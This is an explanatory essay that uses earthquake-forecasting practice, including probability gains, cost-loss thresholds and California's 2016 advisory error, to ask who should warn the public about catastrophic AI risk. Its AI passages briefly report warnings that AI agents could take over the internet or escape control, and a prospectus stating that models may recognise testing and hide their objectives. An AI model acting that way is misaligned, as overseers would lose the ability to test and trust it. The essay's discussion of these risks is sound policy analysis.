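# Who should be authorized to warn the public about unlikely but catastrophic AI risks

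## What does it mean to be authorized to warn of an unlikely catastrophe?

A public warning is a statement that some danger is greater than usual. Governments decided long ago who issues warnings for several natural hazards. Weather services warn of hurricanes, and in some countries a civil protection agency warns of earthquakes. Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems believe, and now say publicly, that these systems could escape human control, or help someone make a weapon, and so kill a great many people. But there is no comparable arrangement for deciding who has the right or the duty to issue warnings about AI, or in what form. Seismology can offer guidance because a major earthquake is also improbable in any given week, and seismologists have argued for decades about who should tell the public when the probability rises.

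In September 2016, more than 150 small earthquakes struck near the southern end of California's San Andreas fault. The state's Office of Emergency Services asked for an assessment from the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a standing panel of seismologists that advises it. In *The Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm of September 2016* (2016), the council put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more on that fault over the following week at between 0.03% and 1%. The office then issued an advisory, a low-grade official warning to pay attention and prepare, but had to correct the earthquake size in its first notice.

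Ten years later, the warnings were about AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him that the industry should slow down, Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The article also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend and who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. At the end of the month, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described a share prospectus, not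 yet public, in which Anthropic told investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." No public body was responsible for telling people whether the danger had risen, by how much, or what they should do about it.

### A small probability that grows a hundredfold

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a group of geoscientists that the Italian government appointed after an earthquake killed more than 300 people around L'Aquila in April 2009. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), strictly distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction states definitely that an earthquake will, or will not, happen in a given place, period and size range. A forecast gives the probability, above zero and below one, that it will happen. The commission found no reliable method for predicting large earthquakes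 over short periods, so seismologists have to rely on forecasts.

By this standard, most of the AI statements of September 2026 were neither. Amodei named an event and a time period but gave no probability. In the prospectus passages that Reuters quoted, Anthropic's lawyers and executives gave neither a probability nor a time period. Hubinger did make a forecast, but it was a personal one with no published model behind it.

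To say that a danger has grown, a forecaster also needs something to compare it with. The background probability is the long-run chance of the event in a period of the same length when nobody has observed anything unusual. Dividing the current probability by the background probability gives the probability gain. The commission's full report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), illustrates this with a chance of 0.01% that rises to 1% after some small earthquakes that could be foreshocks. If the period is a week, the sum is:

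gain = (1 in 100) ÷ (1 in 10,000) = 100

A large earthquake is a hundred times more likely than usual that week, but there is still a 99% chance that none will come. If seismologists issued a hundred forecasts like this one, and their model was sound, about 99 of the weeks would pass without a large earthquake. The new evidence also makes the outcome harder to predict. Before the small earthquakes, a resident who assumed that nothing would happen would have been right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99% now.

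Real figures are similar. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2010), by Thomas Jordan, who chaired the commission, and Lucile Jones of the US Geological Survey, gives a Californian example. It starts from a 24% chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in 30 years on the southernmost stretch of the San Andreas fault, or 0.0025% a day and about 1 in 5,700 a week. When a swarm of small earthquakes began there in March 2009, the California council raised its estimate to between 1% and 5% over the next several days. The probability was then roughly 100 to 500 times higher than usual, but a large earthquake was still very unlikely.

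The period a probability covers can mislead as easily as the number itself. Hubinger's 10% within a decade sounds far more alarming than 1 in 5,700, but a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 5,000 a week, close to the background figure for that stretch of fault. Hubinger said more than 10% and did not claim an even spread, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. Seismologists can estimate a background probability from how fast a fault slips and from traces of past ruptures. AI risk has no such background probability because there are no past extinctions by AI to count, so anyone who says the chance has doubled is comparing one judgment with another.

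Events with similar odds can also do very different amounts of harm, which is why seismologists separate hazard from risk. Hazard is the chance of a dangerous event, and risk is the harm to expect from it, given the people and property exposed. A fault under a desert and a fault under a city may present the same hazard but very different risks. For AI, the chance that a model escapes its developer's control is a hazard, while the risk depends on what the model can then reach and how quickly people can repair the damage. The engineers who can best judge the hazard may know too little about hospitals or power grids to judge the risk.

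### Which catastrophes, and who might see them coming

California's SB 53, which covers the companies that train the most powerful models, sets a legal threshold for catastrophic risk. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

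That threshold is a sensible minimum, but it is low. The L'Aquila earthquake killed about six times as many people as the threshold requires, and the internet takeover that Amodei described would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, hundreds of times the threshold's property figure. The upper extreme is human extinction, which would kill some eight billion people. A person who warns of "catastrophe" might mean anything in this range, and a probability that is reasonable for one end can be absurd for the other.

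Three kinds of organization are best placed to notice warning signs. Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluators are outside organizations that test developers' models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, do similar testing and research for the state.

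### The five steps of a warning

For a warning to do any good, someone has to observe the signs, assess what they mean for the probability, decide whether to tell the public, and publish a statement, and then other people have to act on it. For earthquakes in California, seismometer networks supply the observations and the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council assesses them. The council reports to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public, and the office decides whether to issue a statement and publishes it. Counties, hospitals and households then act on it. Jordan and Jones write that forecasts have no intrinsic value and gain it only by influencing people's decisions.

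Deciding whether to warn the public is a separate job from assessing the risk, as two cases in California show. In 2001 and again in 2009, after small earthquakes near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault, scientists put the chance of a major earthquake within three days at 1% to 5%, the same alert level both times. State officials issued a formal advisory in 2001 but not in 2009, although the largest shock in 2009 was stronger and closer to the fault. Jordan and Jones count this inconsistency among the system's faults.

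There are still good reasons to give the steps to different bodies. A seismologist can estimate the chance of an earthquake but has no special knowledge of the disruption that closing schools would cause, and no mandate to impose it. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting therefore recommended an independent expert panel that reports to the head of civil protection. It also recommended setting thresholds in advance that tie a given probability to a given action. Officials would then have less room to improvise under pressure.

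An AI developer can end up handling nearly every step of a warning. It sees its own models first, particularly those it uses only internally, and assesses them, and its executives decide what to publish. They also have money at stake, so outsiders can suspect them of keeping quiet to protect sales or of raising the alarm to hobble rivals. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made the second charge against Amodei's essay within hours, saying that it argued for concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would grant access too, according to Berkowitz. If they keep their word, the companies will no longer be alone in observing and assessing their models, but nobody outside the companies has yet taken on the decision about what to publish.

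An AI warning could be wrong at the observation stage, before any expert or official handles it, because models may behave differently when they are tested. Seismologists don't have this problem, since a seismometer doesn't change how a fault behaves. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognize when they are being tested, which limits its ability to judge how safe they are. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company expects its ability to measure its models' alignment might decline, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

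### False alarms and missed dangers

A false alarm is a prediction of an event that never comes. The opposite error is to miss a danger, and it is worse when an official denies the danger before it arrives. In the weeks before the L'Aquila earthquake, a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, made a series of predictions from radon measurements, and at least two were false alarms. Officials answered that no validated method of prediction existed, that earthquake swarms were common in the area, and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small. Each statement was defensible, but many people took them to mean that the danger had not risen at all. By Jordan and Jones's account, most seismologists would have agreed that it was higher than in a quiet week. The result was false reassurance, the impression that a danger is lower than the evidence supports.

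Strictly speaking, a forecast of 1% cannot be a false alarm. The week of the 2016 California forecast ended without a major earthquake, which was overwhelmingly likely according to the forecast itself. The only fair test is to check, across many 1% forecasts, whether the events happen about 1% of the time. Seismologists can do this with thousands of small earthquakes, but nobody can do it with extinction.

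The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting showed that when the probability of an earthquake is always low, an agency that must choose between warning and silence will have a high rate of false alarms, missed earthquakes, or both, whatever rule it follows. Under California's alert levels, an office that warned the public at every 1% to 5% alert should expect nothing to happen after at least 95 of every 100 warnings. An office that waited for a 25% chance would have issued no warnings in nearly twenty years, because the estimates never reached that level, and any earthquake in that time would have come without warning. Seismology alone is not enough to decide which error is preferable, because that depends on how much harm each does and who suffers it.

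### Four meanings of "authorized"

People who ask who is authorized to warn may be asking four separate things.

Being authorized to warn may mean having an exclusive right to issue a certain kind of warning. This monopoly prevents contradictory messages, but if the authorized body wrongly decides not to warn, the public hears nothing. No single body has a strict monopoly on earthquake forecasts in California. *#EarthquakeAdvisory* (McBride, Llenos and colleagues, 2020) describes how the US Geological Survey published its own probabilities alongside the state's in 2016. If one body had held a monopoly on AI warnings in September 2026, it would have ruled out nearly all the warnings the public heard that month.

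An organization authorized to warn the public can also have a duty to do so, which means it must speak when certain facts arise. Most of the duties that now bind AI developers require them to inform investors or the state instead. A company must file a prospectus before it first sells shares. Anthropic's, which became public on October 26, has about 94 pages on threats to the business by Nolan's count, but it is written for investors. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which published the 2016 earthquake advisory, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

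Being authorized can also mean having standing, the recognition that makes people believe a speaker. A statute can name an issuer, a body that publishes warnings in its own name and answers for them, but it cannot make anyone trust that body. The seismologists Jordan and Jones write that after large earthquakes in southern California, a rumor often spreads that seismologists know another is coming and are hiding it to avoid a panic. People who believe the rumor take an official denial as confirmation. Jordan and Jones think the best defense is to publish forecasts openly all the time, so that there is nothing to hide. Hubinger has standing without public office, since people listened to him because of the job he holds.

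Finally, a person may be authorized only in the sense that the law protects them from punishment for speaking. This helps an employee who has seen something alarming, but it obliges nobody to listen. SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. Legislators removed contractors from the protection before the final vote. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a protected employee may take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, a list that does not include the press or the public.

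## How do seismologists calculate a small, changing probability, and when is it worth acting on?

Seismologists can estimate the probability of an unlikely earthquake because earthquakes cluster. One shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Nobody can say when or where the next one will strike, but large groups of earthquakes follow regular patterns. Jones and Reasenberg (1996), in *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California*, compare this to actuarial statistics, where an insurer knows roughly how many customers will die in a year but not which ones.

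### Two patterns in earthquake records

Earthquakes become about ten times less frequent with each one-point increase in magnitude. Of every 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in a region, about ten reach magnitude 5 and one reaches magnitude 6. Seismologists call this the Gutenberg–Richter relation and use a constant, b, to describe how quickly the number falls. When b is 1, the factor is exactly ten. In California b is closer to 0.9, which makes the factor about eight.

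The other pattern, the Omori–Utsu law, describes how aftershocks become less frequent over time. Their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the shock, so the second day brings about half as many as the first, and the tenth day about a tenth.

These patterns also cover the case that matters most for a warning, a small shock followed by a big one. The small one can be identified as a foreshock only in hindsight. Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, write that seismologists know of no physical difference between foreshocks, mainshocks and aftershocks. Any shock may be followed by a larger one. Between 1980 and 2019, more than 10% of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometers. The Japan Meteorological Agency used to leave this possibility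 out of its aftershock forecasts. In 2016, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Kumamoto 28 hours after one of magnitude 6.5, and the agency stopped issuing those forecasts for the first week after a large shock.

### From a rate to a probability

In 1989 Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones of the US Geological Survey combined the two patterns in a single formula. Reasenberg (1994), in *Computer Programs ASPAR, GSAS and ENAS and APROB*, reprinted their paper together with a correction. The formula gives the rate of further shocks:

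λ(t, M) = 10^(a + b(Mm − M)) × (t + c)^(−p)

- λ(t, M) is the expected number of shocks per day of magnitude M or more, at a moment t days after the first shock.
- Mm is the magnitude of the first shock.
- a measures productivity, meaning how many further shocks a first shock of a given size sets off.
- b is the Gutenberg–Richter constant, which sets how fast the numbers fall as magnitude rises.
- p sets how fast the rate falls with time.
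- c is a small constant, in days, that keeps the rate finite at the very start.

Adding up this rate over a period that runs from S days to T days after the first shock gives N, the number of shocks to expect in that period:

N = 10^(a + b(Mm − M)) × [(S + c)^(1 − p) − (T + c)^(1 − p)] ÷ (p − 1)

If the shocks come at random at that rate, the chance of getting none is exp(−N), the number 2.718 raised to the power −N. The chance of getting at least one is therefore:

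P = 1 − exp(−N)

When N is small, P and N are almost the same.

Reasenberg and Jones set the constants to the medians from 62 California sequences between 1933 and 1987 (a = −1.67, b = 0.91, c = 0.05 and p = 1.08). Forecasters rely on these generic values in the first hours, when they know little more than the size of the first shock. As aftershocks accumulate, forecasters blend in values estimated from the sequence itself, which typically get more than half the weight after about a day.

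Take a first shock of magnitude 4.3, the size of the largest in California's 2016 swarm, and the week that begins about a quarter of an hour later (S = 0.01, T = 7.01). For another shock of 4.3 or more, Mm − M is zero, and the sum is:

10^(−1.67) = 0.0214

[0.06^(−0.08) − 7.06^(−0.08)] ÷ 0.08 = 4.96

N = 0.0214 × 4.96 = 0.106

P = 1 − exp(−0.106) = 0.101, or about 10%

Magnitude 7 is 2.7 steps higher, so N shrinks by a factor of 10^(−0.91 × 2.7), which is 0.0035:

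N = 0.106 × 0.0035 = 0.00037

P = 0.037%, or about 1 in 2,700

On the southernmost San Andreas fault, the background probability of a magnitude 7 earthquake is about 1 in 5,700 a week. One magnitude 4.3 shock would roughly triple it. If a day then passes quietly, the same formula gives an added probability of only 0.014% for the following week, so a warning issued a day late would come after the added danger had fallen by more than half.

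This calculation gives a probability near the bottom of the California council's 2016 range of 0.03% to 1%. The formula treats a shock beside the San Andreas fault like any other in the state. As Lin reported in *Spreading the word on earthquake risks* (2016), the council's scientists gave the swarm more weight because it was so close to a fault that can produce a very large earthquake.

As a statewide average, though, 0.037% is probably too high. In 1994 Reasenberg and Jones found an integration error that had made their probabilities too low by up to a factor of about two. By then the US Geological Survey had been issuing public forecasts containing the error for five years. Correcting it raised their estimate of the weekly chance of an equal or larger shock from 4.9% to 10.1%. In 1989 they had pointed out that 4.9% was close to the 5.6% frequency in the southern California record after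 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. The corrected figure is nearly twice that frequency, so their best check on the formula no longer supports it.

Later work also suggests that the formula's probabilities are too high. *Towards a New Zealand model for short term earthquake probability* describes observed foreshock probabilities as significantly lower than formulas of this kind give. *Updated California aftershock parameters*, which uses sequences since 1980, finds a lower average productivity than the 1989 paper did, probably because Reasenberg and Jones had left out sequences with few aftershocks. All 62 of Reasenberg and Jones's sequences began with a shock of at least magnitude 5, so applying the formula to a magnitude 4.3 shock goes beyond the range of their data.

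### What newer models add

The 1989 formula attributes every aftershock to one first shock, but aftershocks can have aftershocks of their own. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of October 1989, Reasenberg could not fit the formula to the full record, mainly because a strong aftershock in April 1990 had started a new sequence.

In the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988, every earthquake, not only the first, can trigger aftershocks, which can trigger more, like infections in an epidemic. The rate of earthquakes at any moment is a steady background rate plus contributions from all earlier earthquakes. Each contribution fades with time, and a further term makes it weaker with distance. Forecasters can simulate the cascade many times and average the results.

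Mizrahi told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, in 2024 that the experts her team consulted regarded ETAS as a good default, although they hesitated to endorse any one model. ETAS represents complicated earthquake sequences better, but neither it nor any other model in official use gives high probabilities for large earthquakes.

### How seismologists test a forecast

The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting asks for evidence that a forecasting method is reliable and has skill before a government relies on it. A method is reliable if, over many trials, events happen about as often as it predicts. It has skill if it does better than a reference forecast, such as the long-term average. A forecaster who quoted the long-term average every week might be perfectly reliable, but would have no skill and would not help officials decide when to warn.

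The commission also wants continuous prospective testing, in which forecasters record their forecasts before the earthquakes happen, because anyone can adjust a model until it fits past earthquakes. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project, organizes prospective tests by third parties so that modelers don't evaluate their own forecasts.

Italy has produced national forecasts every week since 2013, though only authorized officials can see them. The system had a hard test in 2016 and 2017, when destructive earthquakes struck around Amatrice and Norcia in several bursts that did not follow the Omori–Utsu law closely. Marzocchi (2017), in *Progresses and challenges for Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, reported that the system's forecasts of the largest of these earthquakes were reliable and skillful. Marzocchi helped build the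 system, and one earthquake sequence is a small sample. But the forecasts were made before the earthquakes, so nobody could have fitted them to the outcome.

A Californian system did much worse. From 2005 the US Geological Survey ran a website that mapped each day's chance of strong shaking across the state. *On Operational Earthquake Forecast and Prediction Problems* (Kossobokov, Peresan and Panza, 2015) describes a check on 1,060 days of its forecasts. The probabilities implied that about 850 squares on the map would shake strongly, but only about 100 did. All five earthquakes responsible struck where the map showed the lowest risk, about 1 in 10,000 or less. The three critics prefer their own rival method, but an eightfold overcount means the forecasts were unreliable, whoever reports it. The low probabilities where the earthquakes struck are easier to excuse, because many large earthquakes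 have no detectable foreshocks and a model based on clustering cannot forecast those.

Most of the evidence in such tests comes from small and moderate earthquakes. Seismologists then use the Gutenberg–Richter relation to extend the result to rare large ones, and they can go wrong if they assume a maximum magnitude. Japan's official model treated a magnitude 9 earthquake off the northeast coast as impossible. When a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck there in March 2011, nobody warned of a larger one, and the magnitude 9 earthquake came 50 hours later. According to Lin, an experimental model running in a Tokyo laboratory did show a raised probability.

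### When a precaution is worth its cost

Even a well-tested probability doesn't tell anyone what to do. That depends on what a precaution costs and what it would save. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would prevent if the earthquake came, and P the probability of the earthquake while the precaution is in force. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't will lose L with probability P, which is P × L on average. The precaution is worth taking when C is less than P × L, or in other words when:

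P > C ÷ L

The ratio C ÷ L is the cost–loss threshold. Marzocchi and Woo (2009) proposed this kind of reasoning to help officials decide when to call an evacuation for the volcanoes around Naples.

Suppose a family can clear the heavy objects off its shelves for a week at a cost of $5 in time and trouble, and that this would prevent $5,000 of damage and injury in a magnitude 7 earthquake. Clearing the shelves is worthwhile if the probability of that earthquake during the week is above 5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1%. At 1%, the top of the council's 2016 range, the family saves $50 on average for its $5. At 0.04%, close to the bottom of the range, it saves only $2 on average, which is less than the cost.

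The inequality does not include the probability gain, so a hundredfold rise from one in a billion is no reason to move a vase. The background probability does matter, because people should permanently take any precaution that is worth taking in an ordinary week, without waiting for a forecast. A forecast changes the right decision only if the threshold lies between the background probability and the current one. On the southernmost San Andreas fault, in a week when the probability has risen to 1%, this is true of precautions that cost between about 1/5,700 and 1/100 of the loss they would prevent.

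Evacuation rarely falls within that range. In *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016) considered evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day, and valued a life at $1 million. At $50, evacuating someone is worth the cost once their chance of dying that day reaches 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The chance of an earthquake has to be higher than that, because most people survive most earthquakes. If the earthquake would kill one in 20 occupants of the weakest stone houses, its probability has to reach 0.1% that day before evacuating them is worth the cost. For sturdier buildings, where it would kill one in 200, its probability has to reach 1%.

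These figures depend on the value placed on a life, and doubling that value would halve every threshold. They also don't account for people losing patience with repeated evacuations. If officials emptied the stone houses whenever the daily probability was 0.1%, and the forecasts were reliable, there would be about 1,000 days of evacuation for each earthquake on average. The inequality would still justify those evacuations, but residents might stop leaving long before the earthquake came.

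### The case for evacuating L'Aquila

Three months of small earthquakes preceded the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that struck L'Aquila on April 6, 2009. In *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010), three seismologists combined the changing probability of a large earthquake with estimates of casualties and of the cost of evacuation. They concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective. The small earthquakes had clearly raised that probability, but not enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings. They advised officials to concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

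Six years later, Gulia, Wiemer and three other seismologists reached a different answer for L'Aquila. They put the background chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more at 0.002% a day. Two versions of ETAS gave 0.005% and 0.01% just before the earthquake, still far too low to justify evacuation. They then allowed b to change. In the last week before the earthquake, b had dropped from its usual 1.0 to 0.66, meaning an unusually large share of the small shocks were relatively big. In laboratory rock samples, b also drops as stress builds before they break.

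A drop of that size has a large effect because the calculation extends over five units of magnitude, from the smallest shocks in the catalog, at 1.3, to 6.3. For the same number of small shocks, the drop multiplies the expected number of magnitude 6.3 earthquakes by 10^(0.34 × 5), or about 50. With the changing b included, the daily probability peaked at about 0.45%. By this calculation, the risk in the weakest buildings had passed the threshold for a $50-a-day evacuation three days before the earthquake.

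Gulia and colleagues calculated the new result already knowing that the sequence had ended in disaster. They say the method needs testing on many past sequences, including ones that did not lead to a large earthquake, and then on new sequences as they unfold. They also give the low b value an uncertainty of 0.05 either way, which is enough to raise or lower the expected number of large earthquakes by a factor of 1.8.

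With the methods in general use in 2009, officials had no good economic case for ordering an evacuation of L'Aquila. A scenario for another city suggests that the signs would have needed to be much stronger. Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016), in *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, considered a magnitude 6.6 earthquake and found that evacuating parts of the city center would be justified if a foreshock of magnitude 5.5 or more came first. The largest foreshock at L'Aquila had a magnitude of about 4.3.

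None of this justified keeping the odds from residents. A family in an old stone house could have stayed with relatives in a sturdier one nearby for a few nights for much less than $50 per person, so leaving made sense for them at a lower probability than evacuation did for the city.

### Should preparedness change from week to week?

Some seismologists doubt that short-term forecasts are worth giving to the public. Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and G. C. Rogers stated their objection in the title of a 2014 article, *Earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate on a daily or weekly basis*. According to Kossobokov and colleagues, one of their arguments is that people can carry out few protective measures in a day. In *Operational Earthquake Prediction* (2013), Wang argued that attempts at prediction distract from the more important goal of strengthening buildings, and that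 better construction will make prediction less necessary. When California issued its 2016 advisory, he told Lin that the probability had only gone from "practically impossible" to "extremely unlikely."

Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues replied to the critics in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness* (2014). They want short-term forecasts to accompany long-term ones, and they see an alert as a chance to remind residents to make long-term preparations. They argue that critics who fear forecasts would cause panic, or that people would tire of them, underestimate the public's ability to recognize an authoritative source and make sensible decisions. *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014), a summary from the Seismological Society of America, quotes their conclusion that "not communicating is hardly an option."

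Wang and Rogers are right about what saves the most lives. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, which Jordan chaired, also calls strict building codes and the strengthening of old buildings the most effective measures a community can take, and nobody can strengthen a city's buildings in a week. But "extremely unlikely" is not a reason to do nothing. James Goltz, a former California emergency manager, made this point to Lin by comparing earthquakes to rain. Few people would carry an umbrella for a 1% to 5% chance of rain, but getting wet does little harm, while a magnitude 7 earthquake on the San Andreas fault could be a catastrophe. The low probability is a good reason not to evacuate, but it doesn't rule out precautions that cost a thousandth of what they might save.

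Some of these precautions go beyond household chores. During the 2016 swarm, San Bernardino closed its city hall for two days because the building was unsafe in an earthquake. The city had already planned to move out within months, so it gave up little by leaving early. *The potential uses of operational earthquake forecasting* (Field, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) reports a clear consensus among potential users at a workshop that such forecasts could be useful, although that is weaker evidence than a record of people using them well.

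Forecasts are easier to use after a large earthquake, when the probabilities are much higher. Reasenberg's calculation for Loma Prieta gave a 70% chance of at least one aftershock of magnitude 5 or more in the first week. Businesses and residents used the Geological Survey's forecasts to decide when to go back into damaged buildings.

The disagreement about distraction is harder to settle. After an alert, a family might bolt its bookcases to the wall, or it might decide after a quiet week that the danger has passed. Only studies of what people do after alerts could show which happens more often.

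### Who states the hazard and who chooses the action

A hospital, a chemical plant and a family can accept the same forecast and sensibly do different things, because their costs and losses differ. A seismologist can estimate the probability but usually doesn't know those costs and losses. This is a strong argument for the commission's rule that scientists should state the hazard and leave the choice of action to others. Jordan and colleagues add that each group of users should negotiate its own thresholds, rather than have forecasters impose one set on everybody.

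Even seismologists who dislike probabilistic forecasts accept this division of labor. Kossobokov and colleagues report that since 2005 the civil protection agency of Friuli Venezia Giulia, a region in northeastern Italy, has received maps every two months showing the shaking to expect from possible earthquakes. The scientists who draw the maps leave it to the agency to assess the risk and decide what to do.

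In 2009 the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting found no formal method anywhere for turning earthquake probabilities into actions. It wanted the Italian government to publish protocols with its thresholds for action and support them with a cost-benefit analysis. The commission added in its full report that the analysis should include less tangible benefits, such as psychological preparedness. Officials who have followed a published protocol can also explain their decisions afterward, perhaps even in court, since some of the decisions made at L'Aquila led to court cases.

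But officials who set a threshold in advance also have to decide which estimate to compare with it. For L'Aquila, ETAS gave at most 0.01% a day and the calculation with a changing b gave 0.45%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the seismologists who chose the model would in effect have chosen whether to evacuate. The same problem arises when the estimate is a range, as with the California council's in 2016, which extends both below and above the family's 0.1% threshold for clearing its shelves. A workable protocol therefore has to specify the model, and whether to use the bottom, middle or top of a range, before a crisis gives anyone a reason to prefer one answer.

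## Who may issue an earthquake warning?

A protocol that settles the model and the threshold must also specify who publishes the result. In California, a panel of scientists advises, a state office publishes, and others may also speak publicly. Some governments have made it an offense for anyone except the authorized body to issue a warning. The choice of who may speak matters most when the official message is wrong, as California's was in 2016.

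### California's council and its advisories

The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council advises the governor and the director of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It has nine voting members and one non-voting member, according to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*. The council meets when the state geologist or the Cal OES director asks it to, for instance when a small earthquake might be the precursor of a damaging one.

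Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Planning Meeting* (2026) lists nine scientists on the council. The state geologist chairs it, and the other eight are a colleague from the California Geological Survey, two scientists from the US Geological Survey and five from universities. In an emergency, the chair calls the members together by phone and describes the event and the area's seismic history. The members agree on a description of the situation and a recommendation, which the chair confirms to Cal OES by email.

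Cal OES has issued advisories in this way since 1985. *The California Earthquake Advisory Plan* (Roeloffs and Goltz, 2017) counts four up to 1989 and six more after October 1990, when a written plan made the practice official. The scientific case for the advisories is that about 5% of moderate earthquakes in California are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometers. That figure includes any larger earthquake, even a magnitude 5.1 after a magnitude 5.0, so the chance of a destructive one is much smaller.

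If each advisory has a 5% chance of being followed by a larger earthquake, the probability that none of ten will be is 0.95^10, or about 60%. California could easily have followed its plan correctly for 30 years without a larger earthquake ever occurring during an advisory. Such a record can't show whether the advisories are any good, and it gives an impatient official little reason to keep issuing them.

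The same officials wrote a second plan in 1990, for predictions with much higher probabilities. They had in mind Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault where moderate earthquakes had struck about every 22 years. The US Geological Survey had put the chance of another between 1987 and 1993 at 95%. The earthquake came in 2004, according to Oregon State University's *Memories of the Future*. The second plan has three grades (up to 10%, 11% to 49%, and 50% or more), and nobody has ever activated it, according to Goltz's *History of Advisory Plan* (2026). The plan officials have used is the first one, which is for a chance of about 1 in 20.

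Goltz, the former emergency manager who compared earthquakes to rain, managed the development of both plans. In March 2026 he told the council that an advisory is still a reasonable response to unusual earthquakes but that the plan is outdated. He said the council had not always met regularly and that someone should periodically brief Cal OES executives on its work. He also suggested that the council's messages, which have usually stressed how low the probability is, might include where damaging shaking could occur. As a rule of thumb, he would start the procedure after a shock of magnitude 5 or more on a fault with a history of large earthquakes. The largest shocks in the 2016 swarm reached only magnitude 4.3, but the council met because they were so close to the San Andreas fault.

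### The wrong magnitude at Bombay Beach

For its July 2026 meeting, the council prepared a Cal OES review, *Background of the September 2016 Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm*. The swarm began before dawn on September 26, 2016, about 10 kilometers from the small town of Bombay Beach. A magnitude 4.3 earthquake struck at 7:30 that morning, and another of the same size struck at 8:23 that evening. The council met by phone at 8:30 the next morning, 25 hours after the first earthquake of that size and 12 hours after the second.

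The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council's memo to Cal OES gave a probability of 0.03% to 1% for an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more by 9 a.m. on October 4. It recommended alerting local emergency services and said that residents should stay prudently prepared. Cal OES published a notice with the same percentages and deadline, but applied them to any earthquake "as large or larger than the September 26 magnitude 4.3 earthquake." A later calculation put the chance of an earthquake that size or larger at about 30%.

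McBride and colleagues found that the mistake had reduced the official estimate of the hazard by a factor of 500. The figure comes from the Gutenberg–Richter relation with b set to 1:

10^(7.0 − 4.3) = 10^2.7 ≈ 500

For every 500 earthquakes of magnitude 4.3 or more, about one reaches magnitude 7. A reader who knew this and took the notice literally would have started from its top figure, 1%, and divided:

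1% ÷ 500 = 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000

Read literally, then, the state's warning implied that a major earthquake was about a ninth as likely as in an ordinary week, when the chance is about 1 in 5,700. With the value of b that Reasenberg and Jones used for California, the factor is about 290 instead of 500, but the implied chance is still only a fifth of the usual one. The correct figures agree much better, since 30% divided by 500 is 0.06%, which is inside the council's range.

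Few residents would have done this arithmetic. Many more would have read that the chance of another magnitude 4.3 earthquake was at most 1% and concluded that the swarm was practically over.

Members of the council complained to their chair that the notice was misleading and that it named them as the source of the numbers. They were taking the blame for a figure they had never given and had no official way to correct it. They worried that this would damage the council's credibility when it next had something important to say.

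The US Geological Survey had published its own summary with the correct magnitude, so for a few days the public had two official versions. Temblor, an earthquake news site, quoted the state's version, while L.A. Now, a Los Angeles Times news blog, quoted the survey's. Cal OES corrected its notice on September 30, after the Los Angeles Times reported the error.

The correction came with four of the seven days remaining, but the danger had been greatest at the start, so it was too late to help with most of it. According to the review, nearly all the probability had passed by then. The generic aftershock formula gives a lower figure, about three-quarters of the week's added danger, counting from the council's phone call.

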